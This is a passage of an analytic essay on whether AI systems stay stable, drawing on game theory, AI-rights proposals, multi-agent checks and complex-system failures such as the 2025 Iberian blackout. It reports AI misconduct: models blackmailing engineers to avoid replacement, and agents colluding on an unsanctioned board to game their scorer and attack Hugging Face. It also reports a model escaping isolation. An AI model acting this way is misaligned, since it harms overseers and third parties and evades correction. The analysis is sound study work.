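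An assessor who finds something alarming can report it, and Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to the board committee. The company still decides whether to pause a model, and pausing has drawbacks. When OpenAI took the long-horizon model out of use, an employee who posts as roon said that the system was well loved and that its absence slowed the company's own work.

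## The view that stability depends on relations with other agents, people and institutions

An AI system can have relations with more than its overseers. The payments agent also deals with suppliers, banks and other firms' agents, and courts can settle disputes over many of those dealings. People who hold the relational view think the same system may behave well or badly depending on these relations, so its stability is partly a property of the agents, people and institutions around it.

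An AI system's behaviour clearly can depend on the agents around it. In Shah and colleagues' game with coloured spheres, the same trained agent did well beside an expert partner and lost points beside a bad one. The disputed claim is that the right relations can keep a system behaving as intended in unfamiliar conditions, even where design and oversight have failed.

A researcher can test this view by keeping the system fixed and changing one relation, for example giving a supplier a way to complain about the payments agent. If the agent's conduct changes, the relation matters. Swapping the system while keeping the relation fixed shows how much the conduct depends on the system. Claims about AI living in "harmony" or "coherence" with its surroundings can't be tested this way until someone specifies the parties, the relation between them, and what conduct should change if that relation does.

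### Threats under unequal power

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, apply the relational view to models that threaten or deceive people in tests. They argue that a language model learns the patterns of human dealings recorded in its training text, the coercive ones included. To describe these patterns they use the social scientist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to one another in four basic ways:

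- In communal sharing, people treat a group as one and don't keep accounts.
- In authority ranking, subordinates defer, and superiors owe them guidance and protection.
- In equality matching, people take turns, split things evenly or return favours in kind.
- In market pricing, people go by prices, wages and other ratios.

On this account, blackmail combines the coercion found in some hierarchies with a trade, in which the victim gives something in exchange for silence. It is the extreme case in a range that also includes ultimatums and a monopolist's take-it-or-leave-it contract. Models are usually cooperative because most human dealings are, and training on human feedback strengthens this tendency. But the training doesn't remove the coercive patterns, which become more likely when the stakes are high, there are no easy alternatives and the model faces a threat to its continued operation.

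If this is right, the payments agent could be courteous to a thousand suppliers and still threaten the engineer who is about to replace it, even though its goals have not changed. Preventing this would depend largely on changing the agent's situation. Sornette and colleagues recommend delays and several rounds of approval for AI decisions with large or irreversible effects. They also want developers to profile each model on all four kinds of relation and to disclose which behaviour they have tried to filter out.

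The paper reports no experiments, and Anthropic's blackmail experiments support only part of its argument. Kutasov and colleagues also traced the misconduct largely to patterns in the training text. But they nearly eliminated it by changing the training while the balance of power in the dilemmas stayed the same, so unequal power can't be the whole cause. A better test would reduce the inequality in steps, for example by giving the model someone to appeal to, and count the threats at each step.

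Sornette and colleagues also argue that training a model to be moral makes little sense because people don't agree on what morality is. This argument is weaker, because a company can decide that its agent shouldn't blackmail employees without choosing between Confucian and utilitarian ethics.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theory gives the relational view its most precise form. Suppose the payments agent and a supplier's agent trade every month, and each trade is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent can honour the deal or cheat. If both honour it, each gains *R* = 3. If both cheat, each gains *P* = 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains *T* = 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single month, each agent gains more by cheating, whatever the other does, so two self-interested agents both cheat and get 1 each when they could have had 3.

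Repetition can change the result. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to next month compared with this month. It is lower for an agent that is impatient or doubts that it will meet the same partner again. Suppose that each agent is honest until the other cheats, and from then on always cheats. Staying honest is then worth

*R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *w*)

while cheating now brings *T* once and *P* in every later month:

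*T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*)

Honesty is at least as good as cheating if

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

| Situation | *T* | *R* | *P* | Smallest *w* that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cheating becomes more profitable | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Losing the partner matters less | 5 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.91 |

An agent with a *w* of 0.8 stays honest in the first two situations and cheats in the third. Its character is the same in all three. It cheats in the third because it would lose only 0.2 a month if the relationship ended.

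Growing capability can change all of these numbers. A more capable agent may find more profitable ways to cheat, which raises *T*, and may manage better alone, which raises *P*. It may also offer a partner more and get more in return, which raises *R*. If *R* rises to 4 while *P* is 2.8, the smallest sufficient *w* falls back to about 0.45. So in this model, cooperation need not weaken as AI improves. This result depends on each side noticing when the other cheats, which can easily fail to happen, as the split invoice shows.

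### Trade as a reason for peace

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that present law puts people and advanced AI in a prisoner's dilemma. Their argument concerns AI systems that plan strategically, have some goals people don't share, and are powerful enough to be a threat. The law lets owners shut down or retrain such a system at will, so the system has reason to resist and people have reason to attack first. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing.

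A legal right not to be shut down wouldn't reliably solve this. The AI would do better by fighting unless it received more than 1,000, and people would gain nothing by using it unless they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met only if there is more than 4,000 to divide. With 5,000, for example, the AI could receive 1,500 and people could keep 3,500. A promise of this right would also be hard to believe, because every protection for the AI requires people to give something up and they could later withdraw it.

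Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A court could then enforce an exchange of, say, computing time for a vaccine design, but not a treaty in which each side promises not to destroy the other, because a breach might destroy the court too. They hope that many small exchanges would make war worth less than continued trade. For example, if each side gains 3 from every trade and would gain 5,000 from a successful attack, 1,667 trades are worth more than the attack.

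That count gives a trade in the distant future the same value as one today. If the future is discounted, more trades are needed, and if it is discounted steeply enough, no number of trades is enough. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would have only the first effect. If each trade counts *w* times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *w*), which reaches 5,000 only if *w* is at least 0.9994. At 0.99 it is worth only 300. The requirement is less extreme than it looks if trades are frequent, because with 1,000 trades a year, a *w* of 0.9994 per trade means a weight of about 0.55 on the following year. The result depends on how much trade brings in each year compared with what an attack could seize.

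Trust also matters, as the paper acknowledges. Even when lasting trade is the best outcome for both sides, attacking is the best response to an attack. If peace is worth 6,000 to each side and a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker, each side does better by attacking once it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. If peace is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to about 83%. Legal rights could help by showing that people intend to keep trading.

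Some evidence comes from human conflicts. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But in those cases neither side could copy itself or expected to be able to do without the other's labour soon.

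The proposal also aims for less than full stability. An AI that stays peaceful because it benefits from peace may still have goals its developers never intended. It then behaves well only as long as peace benefits it, and unfamiliar conditions can change that.

### When one side needs the other less

The main objection, in the third row of the table, is that the bond weakens if AI systems come to need people less, because losing people as partners would then harm them less. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if people have nothing left to offer, but they give several reasons why that could take a long time to happen.

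One reason an AI might still rely on people is comparative advantage. Suppose a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she hires the accountant. Similarly, an AI that is better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers if its computing time has more valuable uses.

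Whether this works depends on what the AI is short of. An AI that is short of chips can gain by hiring people, who don't need advanced chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI that is short of energy would do better to take theirs. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might remove the energy shortage, for instance by developing fusion power. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that, and today's data centres need large amounts of both chips and electricity.

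War also destroys resources. If it would destroy 20% of them and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40% from fighting, so any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from war and people can expect 8%. A peaceful division can still be better for both, but it might leave people with just over 8%. The reply therefore shows that peace can last even when people are much weaker than the AI, but not that people would fare well under it.

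Salib and Goldstein also reply that rights make punishment possible, because an AI with property has something to lose. They would forbid AI systems to improve themselves without human oversight or to buy weapons and political influence, and they wouldn't grant rights to reproduce or to full privacy. They admit that rights could increase the danger if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed or feared people. The prohibitions would have to prevent that, and somebody would have to detect breaches, so the relational scheme again depends on oversight.

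The blogger guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, gives a reply that doesn't depend on trade. Secure property is a convention that protects every owner, so if AI systems took the property of people who no longer work, they would weaken the convention that protects their own property.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they couldn't recover their loans if the Inquisition imprisoned the debtor. Taking one group's property therefore harmed others, as Guive would predict, but the Inquisition did it anyway. AI systems might also be better than seventeenth-century merchants at agreeing on a rule that protects their own property but not people's.

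### Checks among many agents

Most of these arguments treat AI as one party. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) instead start from the possibility that general ability will first appear in groups of specialised agents, even though no agent has it alone. They call this the patchwork AGI (artificial general intelligence) hypothesis. If it is right, testing each agent separately will miss what the group can do.

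The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, propose putting such agents in "sandbox economies" that are wholly or partly closed off from the outside world. Market rules would govern dealings between agents, supplemented by audit records, reputations and oversight. A related paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), explains how reputation could work. Agents that are consistently useful could charge more, and their record would attract other agents. This requires the system to credit each agent accurately when many contribute to one result.

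Reputation can raise *w*, since an agent that cheats one partner loses business with others. But this requires a lasting identity, because a bad record hardly matters to an agent that can return under a new name or whose run ends tomorrow. Buyers also reward what they can see, so a payments agent that splits invoices without getting caught would earn an excellent reputation for speed.

Checks between agents have a different weakness. Suppose that five AI checkers examine each payment and that each misses 10% of faulty ones. If their misses are independent, the chance that all five miss the same fault is

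0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that 5% of faults are of a kind that none of the five can recognise, perhaps because all of them learned from similar data. They then miss at least 1 fault in 20, which is 5,000 times as many. Fifty checkers would do no better.

Each checker could still miss 10% of faults when tested alone, so individual scores wouldn't reveal the problem. The company would have to plant known faults and count how often all the checkers miss the same one, and even that test only covers faults somebody thought to plant. A checker that works differently, such as the fixed program that enforces the transfer limit, may add more protection than another copy of the same model.

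### What agents did for one another in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents developed a division of labour, norms and mutual help without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

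Most agents on the board had accidentally been given an impossible task. They organised themselves to trick the program that scored their work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents that accepted assignments often passed parts on to others. The agents used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work, though this sometimes failed and led to conflict.

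Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the rest. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Their choice fits the repeated game in one respect, since an agent near the end of its run has little to lose.

Of 533 agents that had been using the board for some hours, over 90% quickly joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their tasks. They joined because they thought the results would be widely useful and because they tended to help their "peers".

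Many agents were already looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, and the impossible tasks gave them a motive, so their relations with each other weren't the only cause of the misconduct. The board gave the misconduct more reach and persistence. METR judges that the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. The best test would compare the same agents with and without a board, but METR couldn't run it because it had no access to the main model.

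This case weakens the hope that agents will keep one another in line. Specialisation, shared norms and a willingness to make sacrifices helped the group pursue its goal, which was to cheat. The size of the group also did not protect it from a shared mistake. The agents believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions to see how they had reached an answer, and hundreds of them worked on ways to defeat this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on any such check.

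At least one agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong asked for the agent's name, so that people could set a precedent of honouring agents that refuse. This would be a small reputation system of the kind *Virtual Agent Economies* describes, with people deciding what earns a good reputation. It is unknown whether it would influence later agents.

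### When every system is aligned and people still lose influence

The Hugging Face agents misbehaved both individually and together. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their future even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

One argument is that institutions serve people partly because of voting and law, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can ignore them for long. If AI systems take over most of this work, institutions will have less reason to serve people. For example, thousands of companies might replace their bookkeepers with AI payments agents that never break a rule. Each company would get what it wanted, but the bookkeepers would lose their wages and the power to refuse to work, and the government would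 collect less of its revenue from people like them.

A company that held back would lose business to its competitors, so no single owner can easily stop the process. Losses in one area can also spread to others. People with less economic power have less say over laws, and weaker laws make it harder to win economic power back. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each system is not enough, because the result depends on how the systems, their owners and institutions affect one another.

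Critics of Salib and Goldstein's scheme worry about the same change, but here it could happen without a hostile AI or an attack. People's share could shrink through thousands of lawful decisions, much as it shrinks in the peaceful bargain when one side grows stronger.

The argument doesn't show that this will happen. Pensioners keep their property and votes after they stop working, so influence can outlast economic usefulness, at least when most other voters are still working or expect to retire themselves. Aligned AI systems could also warn people early and help them organise, if the systems' owners want them to. It is hard to judge from history how much votes and property would protect people if most of the population were no longer needed for work, because no large modern society has been in that position.

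## What is known about how complex systems break down

Long before AI agents existed, researchers in several fields worked out why some large systems survive trouble and others collapse. All four views borrow from this work. Pessimists about control cite the claim that some accidents are inevitable. Designers rely on modular parts and on tuning a system against expected disturbances. Overseers need to know how long they have before a fault spreads, and people who emphasize relations need to know which relations stabilize a system. Each of these results depends on assumptions, several of which don't hold for AI agents.

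### Modularity and the two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces if the phone interrupts him. Hora puts ten parts together into a stable unit, joins ten of those units into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1) of ten pieces each, but when the phone rings he loses only the assembly he is working on.

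Suppose that each time either man adds a piece, there is a 1% chance that the phone rings. The chance that Tempus gets through a whole watch without a call is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 43 in a million. If *p* is the chance of a call at each step, the average number of steps it takes to add *n* pieces in a row without interruption is

((1 − *p*)<sup>−*n*</sup> − 1) / *p*

For Tempus, *n* is 1,000, so a watch takes about 2.3 million steps. For Hora, *n* is 10, so each assembly takes about 10.6 steps and all 111 take about 1,174. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast.

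Simon's own figure is about 4,000. He counted five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, which is roughly what an interrupted attempt loses. But nine attempts in ten succeed, and those take the full ten steps. Simon himself warned against taking the number seriously, and it depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of a call per step | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Hora's advantage |
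|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | None (he is 11% slower) |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 1% | 2.3 million | 1,174 | About 2,000 times |
| 2% | 30 billion | 1,243 | About 24 million times |

In a quiet workshop, the two methods look much the same, though Hora's seems slightly wasteful. Someone who tested both men there would learn almost nothing about how they perform on a busy day. Anyone who tests an AI system under mild conditions and then uses it under harsher ones has the same problem.

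Hora's method also requires each finished unit to be sound, so modularity protects against interruptions much better than against unnoticed errors. If the payments agent saves its work after matching each invoice to an order, a crash loses only the work on one invoice. But if the agent matched an invoice to the wrong order, it saves that mistake too, and every later stage builds on it.

### Size, connections and the kind of relation

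In 1972, the ecologist Robert May asked whether large ecosystems with many connections are harder to keep in balance than small ones. His model has *S* species. Each of them, left alone, returns to its normal numbers after a small disturbance, and May set the speed of that return to 1. Each species has a chance *C*, called the connectance, of affecting any other. The strength of each effect is a random number, as likely to be negative as positive, with standard deviation σ. When *S* is large, the system is almost certain to be stable if

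σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certain to be unstable if σ√(*SC*) is above 1. "Stable" here means that the system goes back to its balance after any small disturbance. The square root appears because about *SC* random effects act on each species, and since some are positive and some negative, they partly cancel.

With σ = 0.25 and *C* = 0.1, a system of 100 species gives 0.79 and is stable, while one of 200 species gives 1.12 and is unstable. The limit is 160 species. The individual species and connections are no worse in the larger system, so studying them one at a time wouldn't reveal the instability.

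May's connections were random, but relations in nature come in types. Allesina and Tang (2011), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out the limit for several of them. Their thresholds give very different sizes for the same σ and *C*:

| Relation within each pair | What happens when one species grows | Threshold for σ√(*SC*) | Largest stable *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | The other's response pushes it back | 2.75 | About 1,210 |
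| Random | The response may go either way | 1 | 160 |
| Mixture of competition and mutualism | The other's response pushes it further | 0.61 | About 60 |

If rabbits multiply, foxes multiply too and eat more rabbits, which brings the number of rabbits back down. Mutualists, such as a plant and its pollinator, each benefit when the other becomes more numerous, so an increase in either one leads to a further increase. Competition also amplifies increases, because a species that grows suppresses its rival and so faces less competition.

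Allesina and Tang examined the system's eigenvalues, which give the rates at which disturbances grow or fade. For a large system, these fill an ellipse whose half-width is σ√(*SC*)(1 + τ), and the system is stable if the half-width is below 1. The number τ measures whether the two effects in a pair tend to have the same sign. It is 0 for random connections, −2/π for predators and prey, and 2/π for the mixture. For stability, σ√(*SC*) must therefore be below 1/(1 + τ), which is 1 for random connections, 2.75 for predators and prey, and 0.61 for the mixture. These limits differ only because of how the effects are paired, since all three systems have, on average, the same number of positive and negative effects with the same strengths.

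Some of their other results are counterintuitive. Arranging predators and prey as in a realistic food web reduced the largest stable system in one set of simulations from 482 species to 202. A large share of weak connections made systems of mutualists or competitors more stable but made predator-prey systems less stable, so weaker connections are not always safer.

May's result assumes that σ stays the same as the system grows. If connections instead weaken fast enough as their number rises, there is no limit on the system's size. Large ecosystems do persist, which *Glassy features and complex dynamics in ecological systems* (2022) describes as a long-standing puzzle for the theory. Part of the explanation is presumably that ecosystems are not random collections of species, since species that can't live together die out.

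A system can also return to balance without behaving as intended. A group of agents that all cheat could be stable in May's sense if an agent that briefly became honest soon went back to cheating.

### Tuning a system for expected trouble

Jean Carlson and John Doyle, whose remark about robust yet fragile systems Woods quotes, proposed an explanation of the pattern in 1999, which they called highly optimized tolerance. One of their models is a forest in which sparks land more often in some places than in others, and a fire burns every tree connected to the one it starts in. Someone who knows the pattern of sparks can plant the forest densely and put most of the firebreaks where sparks usually land. The forest then yields a lot of timber, and nearly all its fires are small. But it has few firebreaks where sparks are rare, so a spark there, or a gap in a firebreak, can lead to an enormous fire.

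A small calculation shows the same trade-off. Suppose the payments company has 100 hours a week for checking invoices. Of the faulty ones, 99% contain ordinary errors and 1% are frauds. Assume that the average loss from a fault, in thousands of dollars, is 100 divided by the hours spent on that kind of fault. The best plan is to divide the hours in proportion to the square roots of the two frequencies, which gives about 91 hours to errors and 9 to fraud:

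| Plan | Average loss per fault when 1% are frauds | Average loss per fault when half are frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned (91 and 9 hours) | $1,200 | About $6,000 |
| Even (50 and 50 hours) | $2,000 | $2,000 |

The tuned plan is clearly better until conditions change, and then it is three times as bad. The company hasn't made a mistake, given what it knew, and it can limit the damage by noticing the change and moving its hours.

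Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, had proved a stricter trade-off for feedback control in the 1940s. Let *A*(ω) be the size of the effect that a disturbance of frequency ω has on a system with feedback, divided by the size it would have without feedback. A value below 1 means that feedback suppresses the disturbance, and a value above 1 means that feedback makes it worse. Then

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ln *A*(ω) dω = 0

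So suppressing disturbances at some frequencies requires amplifying them at others. If feedback cuts disturbances to a tenth of their size across a band of frequencies one unit wide, it could balance this by making them 3.2 times as large across a band two units wide, or 1.26 times as large across ten units. Real equipment responds only to a limited range of frequencies, so engineers can't spread the amplification over an unlimited band. The formula holds for linear systems that are stable without feedback and respond weakly enough to very fast disturbances. If the system is unstable without feedback, the integral is positive, and the same suppression requires more amplification.

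Engineers put the amplification that Bode's integral requires at frequencies where they expect few disturbances, and the system becomes fragile if disturbances then arrive at those frequencies. The integral doesn't by itself imply this fragility to the unexpected.

Protecting a system against one kind of failure does not always make it more vulnerable to another, though people sometimes cite these results as if it did. The trade-off in the invoice example comes from a fixed budget, and with 200 hours the company could halve both kinds of loss. Bode's integral is exact, but it applies only to one class of control systems, which does not include language models. A few varied training levels corrected much of the CoinRun agent's fault, and no known theorem implies that the agent had to get worse at something else.

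### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that combine two properties. One is complex interaction, where parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't immediately see. The other is tight coupling, which leaves operators little time to work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in this kind of system, even if they are rare.

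Perrow thought that better management couldn't fully prevent accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems. When parts interact unexpectedly, the people on the spot need freedom to improvise, but tight coupling requires drilled responses under central control, and an organisation can't easily have both. Extra safety devices may not help either, because they add more parts that can interact. He concluded that society should give up a few technologies, including nuclear power.

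A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to contradict him. On aircraft carriers, planes land on a short, crowded deck with remarkably few disasters. The researchers traced this to constant training, overlapping checks, and a practice of shifting authority to whoever knows most when the pace rises. Even a junior member of the deck crew can stop a landing. They found similar habits in air traffic control and at a nuclear power station. They argued that an organisation can have both central discipline and local freedom by switching between them.

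Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues criticised both sides in 2009. They pointed out that pilots landing on an aircraft carrier can usually abort and try again, and that air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps planes well apart. These systems are therefore less tightly coupled than Perrow's worst cases, so their good record doesn't refute him. It does show that designers can reduce coupling, which Perrow treated as more fixed than it is.

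Their main objection is that both sides confuse safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system of reliable parts can still be unsafe. Investigators think the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its legs sent a brief false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software responded by shutting down the engines. The legs and the software each behaved as their designers had specified. The split invoice is similar because the bank and the limit program both work correctly.

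Leveson's criticism seems right, and it exposes a weakness in Perrow's theory. If people judge how complex and tightly coupled a system was only after it fails, they can use the theory to explain any accident but not to predict one. The theory is more useful as a set of questions to ask beforehand about particular interactions and the time available to deal with them.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

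The blackout that cut off electricity to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal involved many of these mechanisms. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the final report of a 49-member panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. Experts from two unaffected operators led the panel, which concluded that many interacting factors, rather than a single cause, led to the blackout.

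Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. A surplus raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers it. Heavily loaded power lines absorb reactive power, while lightly loaded ones produce it (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*).

The main events, from the panel's findings, were these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power on the Iberian grid swings back and forth 0.63 times a second |
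| 12:19–12:22 | A slower swing develops between Iberia and eastern Europe |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and the voltage rises |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, losing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, losing 928 MW |
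| 12:33:19 | Iberia begins to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects, and the collapse is complete |

The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the Granada disconnection, so the final stage was very tightly coupled, but the conditions for it had built up over half an hour.

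High voltages built up before the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 partly because of how operators had stopped earlier swings on the grid. They had reconnected ten high-voltage lines and reduced exports to France, which left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. During the swings, when the voltage was too low, operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch in the rest by hand, and they ran out of time. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

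Most renewable plants in Spain made things worse because a rule had them absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that if the proportion was about 0.2, the 500 MW fall in output removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption just when the grid needed more. The generation lost near Granada had been absorbing another 165 MVAr. Each disconnection therefore raised the voltage at the plants still connected, which led more of them to disconnect. Reinforcing relations of this kind lower the threshold in Allesina and Tang's table.

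Several protections failed or did harm:

- Overvoltage relays disconnect a plant to save its equipment. They did so here, and each disconnection increased the danger to the other plants. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the main grid was at 417.9 kilovolts, well below Spain's limit of 435, as Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports. The relay responded to the voltage on the transformer's other side.
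- Some plants had set their relays below the required threshold or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the rules themselves left almost no margin, since operators could let the voltage reach 435 kilovolts and some generators had to stay connected only up to that level.
- Conventional power stations could have adjusted their absorption to the voltage. Some did less than the rules required, and they faced no financial penalty for it.
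- Automatic load shedding cuts off customers when the grid's frequency falls, which normally means that there is too little generation. It worked exactly as its designers intended. But customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so cutting them off raised the voltage again and led to further disconnections, as Bialek describes.

The load shedding is close to a textbook case of highly optimized tolerance. Engineers had built Spain's defences mainly against a shortage of generation, and load shedding, which helps in a shortage, did harm in an overvoltage. Adding more protection of a familiar kind might not have worked either. Heavy spinning machines provide inertia, which slows changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much more inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

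The failure barely affected the rest of Europe because the links to France disconnected. This seems to be the benefit Simon saw in separable units, although the separation did not save the unit that failed.

The official European definition of a voltage violation suited slower events than the blackout in Spain on 28 April 2025. Under that definition, an overvoltage counts as a violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces part of the panel's report, which states that the voltage in Spain stayed above 1.1 times its reference value for 16 seconds. Spain therefore had no voltage violation, as officially defined, before the whole country lost power.

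Perrow's theory fits the speed of the collapse and the unexpected link between damping a swing and raising the voltage. Its claim that such accidents are inevitable fits much less well. Portugal already required renewable plants to help control the voltage, and Bialek says its grid had no voltage problem of its own before the collapse in Spain brought it down. The panel's remedies all use existing technology. Power Magazine notes that the panel found very similar causes behind a 2024 grid failure in southeastern Europe.

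Albustami and Taha also tested whether operators could detect the danger in advance. Their method calculates the voltage that each relay will measure in the short time before it reacts. On a simulated 2,000-node grid reproducing the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that set off a further disconnection within that time. This is encouraging, but they knew which mechanism to look for because the blackout in Spain had already happened.

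### Which results carry over to AI

May's criterion is of little use for predicting what happens inside a trained neural network, because training makes the connections far from random and an ordinary language model has no equilibrium for a disturbance to upset. Engineers do use similar mathematics to set a network's initial random connections. They scale the strength of each connection roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of inputs, so that signals neither explode nor fade away. After training, this calculation no longer applies in any simple way.

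A group of interacting agents is a better match. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared a message board in July 2026, and anything one of them posted could reach all the others, so *C* could have been close to 1. If their effects on one another had been random, May's criterion would require σ to be below 0.029 for stability. If every effect had been reinforcing, Allesina and Tang's criterion for pure mutualism would require σ to be below about 0.001. These figures illustrate how much weaker mutual influence must be for a system to stay stable when every agent can reach every other and all the effects are reinforcing. They aren't predictions, because nobody has measured σ for AI agents, and the agents' behavior may not follow equations of this kind at all.

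Developers can still apply the part of the result about pairs by testing whether one agent's misconduct makes another's more or less likely. The spread of the Hugging Face attack suggests that it made misconduct more likely on OpenAI's board. A checker that becomes stricter as it sees more suspicious payments has the opposite effect, much as foxes limit the number of rabbits. But if the checker and the agent are rewarded for the same completed payments, they may become mutualists, each making the other's misconduct more likely.

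Simon's result holds only if interruptions hit one unit at a time. Copies of one AI model can fail together because they share blind spots, or because they receive the same faulty update or read the same malicious message within minutes of each other. Spain's rooftop solar panels were a mild example. Data from two manufacturers show that many panels, though owned by separate households, disconnected as the voltage rose, because their protection reacted to the same signal in the same way. AI agents therefore count as separate units only if they have different weaknesses as well as different tasks.

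Tight coupling is the idea that applies best to AI systems, because it depends mainly on how long things take. Suppose a fault makes the payments agent send a wrong payment to a new account every ten seconds, and a person needs 20 minutes to notice and block it. By then, the agent has sent 120 payments. If the company holds every payment to a new account for an hour, the person can cancel all 120. Faster oversight would also help, within the limits set by delayed correction, but the hold works without it.

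Many AI systems can tolerate delays, unlike a power grid, which has to balance supply and demand at every moment. A company that uses AI to process invoices, for example, can let them wait in a queue. It loses that slack once its customers depend on instant payment, or if it puts an AI in charge of something that can't pause. So how tightly coupled an AI system is depends partly on where people choose to use it, and they will be tempted to accept less slack as AI becomes more capable.

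None of these results covers systems whose parts make plans. A relay always disconnects at its threshold, and a watch part stays where it is put. OpenAI's long-horizon model, by contrast, kept trying until it got out of its isolated environment. A boundary that would contain an ordinary fault may therefore fail against an agent that searches for gaps in it. Agents can also create connections that the designer didn't plan, as they did when they found a way to share a message board, so the values of *S* and *C* that the designer calculates before release may be wrong a day later.

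Replanning can also stop a cascade. Spain's relays could not take into account that disconnecting one plant endangered the next. Suppose a bank's fraud filter blocks a payment, and a thousand companies' agents all respond by retrying through other banks, whose filters then start blocking too. An agent that recognised the pattern could stop retrying and ask a person, which a relay cannot do. But an agent determined to get its own supplier paid might also recognise the pattern and hurry to send its payment before the remaining banks start blocking.

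## Whether good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar conditions, and whether tests can show it

An agent's training probably never covered a blocked payment, so its reaction to one depends on what it learned from other cases. Researchers can't observe every future situation, but they can train a model on one kind of behaviour and measure what else changes.

### Emergent misalignment

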